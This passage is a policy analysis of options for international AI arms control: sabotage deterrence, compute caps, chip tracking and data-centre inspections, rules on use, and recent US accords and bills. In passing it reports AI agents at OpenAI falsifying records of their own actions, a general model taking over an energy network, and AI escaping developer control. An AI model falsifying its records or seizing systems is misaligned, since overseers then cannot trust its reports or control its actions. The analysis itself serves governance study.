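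*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written at OpenAI, applies the scheme to large general-purpose models and finds that the answer varies by stage, from raw materials to use. It rates algorithms as very hard to tell apart and data as hard. Computing power is slightly easier, because chips are physical objects and large training runs use conspicuous amounts of electricity, but these signs show only that someone is training a model, not what it is for. An observer could learn more about the owner's purpose from the fine-tuning data than from the much larger and more general pretraining data, but fine-tuning takes so few resources that a state could do it after the inspectors leave.

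Military hardware is the easiest to recognise. Hickey gives the example of Aegis, an American missile defence system that works against short- and medium-range missiles. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported deploying it in the Black Sea because it would have done little against Russian missiles. That limit meant the United States could credibly show that its concern was Iran. A general model that can learn to track one kind of missile may also learn to track another, so its owner cannot offer the same assurance.

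Hickey also proposes a rough measure of how closely civilian and military progress are linked. If civilian ability rises by x per cent and military ability rises by y per cent as a result, the measure is the ratio y/x. The closer it is to 1, the harder it is to tell the two apart. In 2024 Hickey judged the ratio low, because armed forces had barely adopted these models and needed far more reliability than the models offered. The ratio may still be low for battlefield weapons, but that is much harder to believe for computer attacks now that GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose product, has taken over the Zero Energy network.

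Both works are about whether a use is military, not whether a model is dangerous. Inspectors looking for dangerous models would have a harder task, because they could not narrow the search to military bases and contractors.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States that can't write a workable ban might still deter one another from racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that this is already the default. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state with vastly superior AI could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the system, and could endanger everyone if it lost control. Its rivals would therefore disable any project to build such a system before it was finished, and a state that expected this would not try.

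A rival could start by spying on researchers' phones and work chats, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally resort to missiles and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect itself by building underground, which could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They suggest formal understandings against such fortification, similar to the superpowers' 1972 agreement to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

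This kind of threat needs a trigger. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect its AI project to be sabotaged if any rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk". They mainly have in mind a bid for a "strategic monopoly", meaning complete dominance over other states. One route to it is fully automated AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion. Their example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. If this made overall progress ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

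From outside, a recursion would look much like ordinary business, with a company running many copies of its own model in its own data centre, as several companies do now. OpenAI has announced that it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An analyst in Beijing could reasonably read that either as a bid for dominance or as a company telling investors its plans.

The trigger can therefore fail by missing a real bid for dominance or by mistaking an ordinary project for one, and guarding against either error makes the other more likely. Suppose a state watches 50 large foreign AI projects, one of which is a real bid. Its intelligence service recognises a real bid 90 per cent of the time, and mistakes an ordinary project for one 10 per cent of the time. On average it will raise about six alarms, five of them false. If the service demands stronger evidence, it might mistake an ordinary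 project for a real bid only 1 per cent of the time, but miss the real bid half the time. About half its alarms would still be false. The numbers are invented, but the problem arises because real bids are rare among commercial projects.

A project could also go unnoticed because there is nothing new to see. Better algorithms can produce a much stronger model on the same chips, and a company can use that model for months before selling it. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold focuses his criticism on observation in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), which warns that states could miss breakthroughs or launch needless attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats mutual sabotage as a possible default, but says it would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's projects well enough.

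Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this. They point out that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so nobody has to rely on spies alone or attack a data centre serving only consumers. They want each side to explain its escalation ladder in advance and to prefer cyberattacks to missiles, so that a mistake would do less harm. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, only until states have built something better.

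The case for inspections is strong, but inspectors would still need to know which projects count as destabilising. Under deterrence, each government decides this privately instead of by treaty. That makes an agreement easier to reach, but it also makes misunderstandings more likely.

The preference for quiet attacks is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But a government can't learn from a punishment it mistakes for a software fault, and it may blame a rival for an accidental fault. They also say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, which may be possible even when nobody can identify a particular attack.

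Nuclear deterrence had a clearer trigger, because it threatened retaliation for an attack. Sabotaging an unfinished AI project is closer to a preventive strike. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not go ahead, but Israel and the United States did bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, and inspectors have since been unable to account for the enriched uranium. An attack on a data centre could similarly end any access inspectors had, while copies of the model's weights survived elsewhere.

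Companies cannot know in advance what this kind of deterrence would cost them. They would have to build large data centres far from cities and accept that a foreign government may damage them. Customers and researchers often share the same chips, so hospitals and banks could lose a service because of work they knew nothing about.

### The same cap for everyone

Instead of classifying models, states could limit how much computing anyone may use to train one. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would do this, led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training above 10²³, and require monitoring of training between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with a cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have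 to keep it in a declared facility.

The main cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, and neither of those thresholds is a ban. DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, used more than three times the computing the cap would allow, and Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times as much. Even the largest version of Evo 2, a DNA model, would exceed the cap unless the parties exempted it.

The limit on cluster size fits the training cap well. At the 40 per cent efficiency typical of large runs, 16 H100 chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But 16 chips can hold a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B in memory, so a group within the limit could still run a powerful model that it had stolen or downloaded.

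People could keep using existing models, so a law firm would keep its current assistant. The AI companies would lose their next product and the one after that. Because all of them would be held back, the usual objection that a company that holds back will lose customers to a competitor would not apply. Over time, others who would have benefited from a better model, including hospitals and drug researchers, would also miss out.

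The cap would also become less effective over time. If the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps halving every eight months, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take fewer than 10²⁴ in about four and a half years. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research, including work on more efficient training. Those restrictions would be much harder to enforce, since developing a new algorithm may take only a few people and a modest number of chips. They would also bring back the need to classify, because somebody would have to decide which research is dangerous.

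Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep to any voluntary halt. They argue that armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger a pause, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Under a flat cap, states would not have to argue over whether a particular model had crossed a danger threshold. But they would have at least as much reason to cheat, so enforcement would depend on finding the chips.

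### Declared and inspected data centres

A less drastic agreement would let companies train what they like but require them to declare where their chips are and admit inspectors. It would limit nothing by itself, but it would give states time to react and make a later cap possible.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how the tracking could work, though their aim is to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. Sellers of advanced chips would apply for a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Firms with a strong compliance record might earn an exemption if they reported every resale or move. Cameras would confirm that the chips stay where the owner declared them. Chips could also check their own location by exchanging signals with several fixed stations and measuring the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth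 of a second is at most 150 km from the station. That is precise enough to tell which country a chip is in, and the chip could switch itself off if it left that country.

Current tracking is much weaker. Hashim and colleagues report that members of Congress questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in December 2026 about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he hadn't known about the diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren also challenged his earlier claim to have counted every chip Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed. If a seller and its government can't agree on what happened to one customer's chips, a treaty could not start from an accurate count.

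Inspections inside the building would reveal more than cameras can. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspectors to count missiles, read their serial numbers and watch the parties destroy the weapons. The inspections were to stop after a set period, which limited how much each side could learn about the other's forces. Hickey thinks states could inspect data centres in a similar way, but that the idea needs more work. Inspecting software gives less lasting assurance than confirming that a missile has been destroyed, because an operator can replace the software in a weapon or a data centre soon after the visit.

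Hickey therefore suggests that states also test each other's models directly. This "Digital Treaty on Open Skies" is named after an agreement that let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another. Testing products already on sale would reveal few secrets, but it would also reveal little about models that a government or company keeps private.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that, to protect secrets, an AI system could inspect code and commands on site and report only whether the operator was complying. This could ease the conflict between detection and disclosure that Vaynman and Volpe describe, because the system, unlike a human inspector, need not retain what it reads. But both governments would have to trust the system and trust that the records it read were genuine. The July incident at OpenAI, in which agents falsified some records of their own actions, shows that genuine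 records are not easy to ensure. The system would also need a definition of a forbidden project before it could rule one out.

An agreement to declare data centres would cost most customers less than the other agreements. Chip makers and cloud companies would pay for licences and equipment, and might lose foreign buyers who don't want chips that the seller's government can disable. AI companies would risk exposing how they train their models. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence to prevent this, even though the evaluators came from its own country.

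### Rules about what people do with AI

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of possession. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this for chemical and biological weapons. It banned their use in war, which other states could see most easily, but did not ban their production. Klyman and Piliero favour the same approach for AI.

States could agree not to use AI agents against one another's hospitals and power grids. Hickey also considers red lines for particular abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, and limits on weapons that use AI. Limits on weapons would be easier to check, since inspectors can count missiles and aircraft without knowing which model runs inside them. These limits would hardly affect commerce, but they would not cover a cyberattack or a pathogen made in an ordinary laboratory.

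A rule on behaviour would let companies build and sell whatever they liked, but other states could respond only after somebody had broken it. Vaynman and Volpe accept this drawback, and it may be tolerable for many cyberattacks because the victim can recover. Such a rule is a poor answer to an engineered epidemic or an AI that has escaped its developer's control.

The victim also has to know whom to blame. Hickey warns that attackers can often hide their identity and intentions, and that an intruder who entered a network for defensive reasons may later use that access to attack. Cheap, capable agents would give more groups the means to attack, leaving investigators with more suspects.

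Some activities are visible before they cause harm, at least to the company that carries them out. Amodei's waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model for AI research, restricts one such activity. It could prevent harm rather than respond to it afterward, but outsiders would need the company's logs to enforce it.

### What the American texts regulate

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not single out a future technology beyond today's products.

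*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes a voluntary accord in which the companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check that the controls work, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. These measures concern how a company manages itself, so they work without a definition of dangerous AI, but they also leave each company considerable freedom to decide what its controls are for.

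The three bills in Congress go further, and they differ most in when the government could step in. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act based a developer's duties on its size and applied the strictest oversight to the largest developers and the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues, although the government could still block a dangerous model.

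Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a government licence before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. The rule takes effect at release, so by itself it would do little about a model that a company keeps for its own research.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican among its sponsors, would cover that gap. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any internal or external deployment. The models would have to meet federal standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The draft would also let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, require companies to stay within limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs used to develop frontier models, which could amount to a cap on computing power.

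Going by these descriptions, neither the accord nor any of the bills names a class of AI separate from the commercial frontier. The accord covers AI in general, and the bills start from the most advanced models, which companies sell or are about to sell. Officials would then decide case by case which of those models are too dangerous. This can work within one country, where a regulator can demand documents and change its standards, and its decisions can be challenged in court. A rival government could hardly accept another state's officials deciding which models are dangerous.

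The SAFE draft comes closest to creating a separate category of dangerous AI through its power to require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. But the ban would cover a way of doing research rather than a kind of system, and companies could do that research with the same model they sell. The draft's timing may matter more than its wording. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, those measures would take effect around June 2028, three months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.
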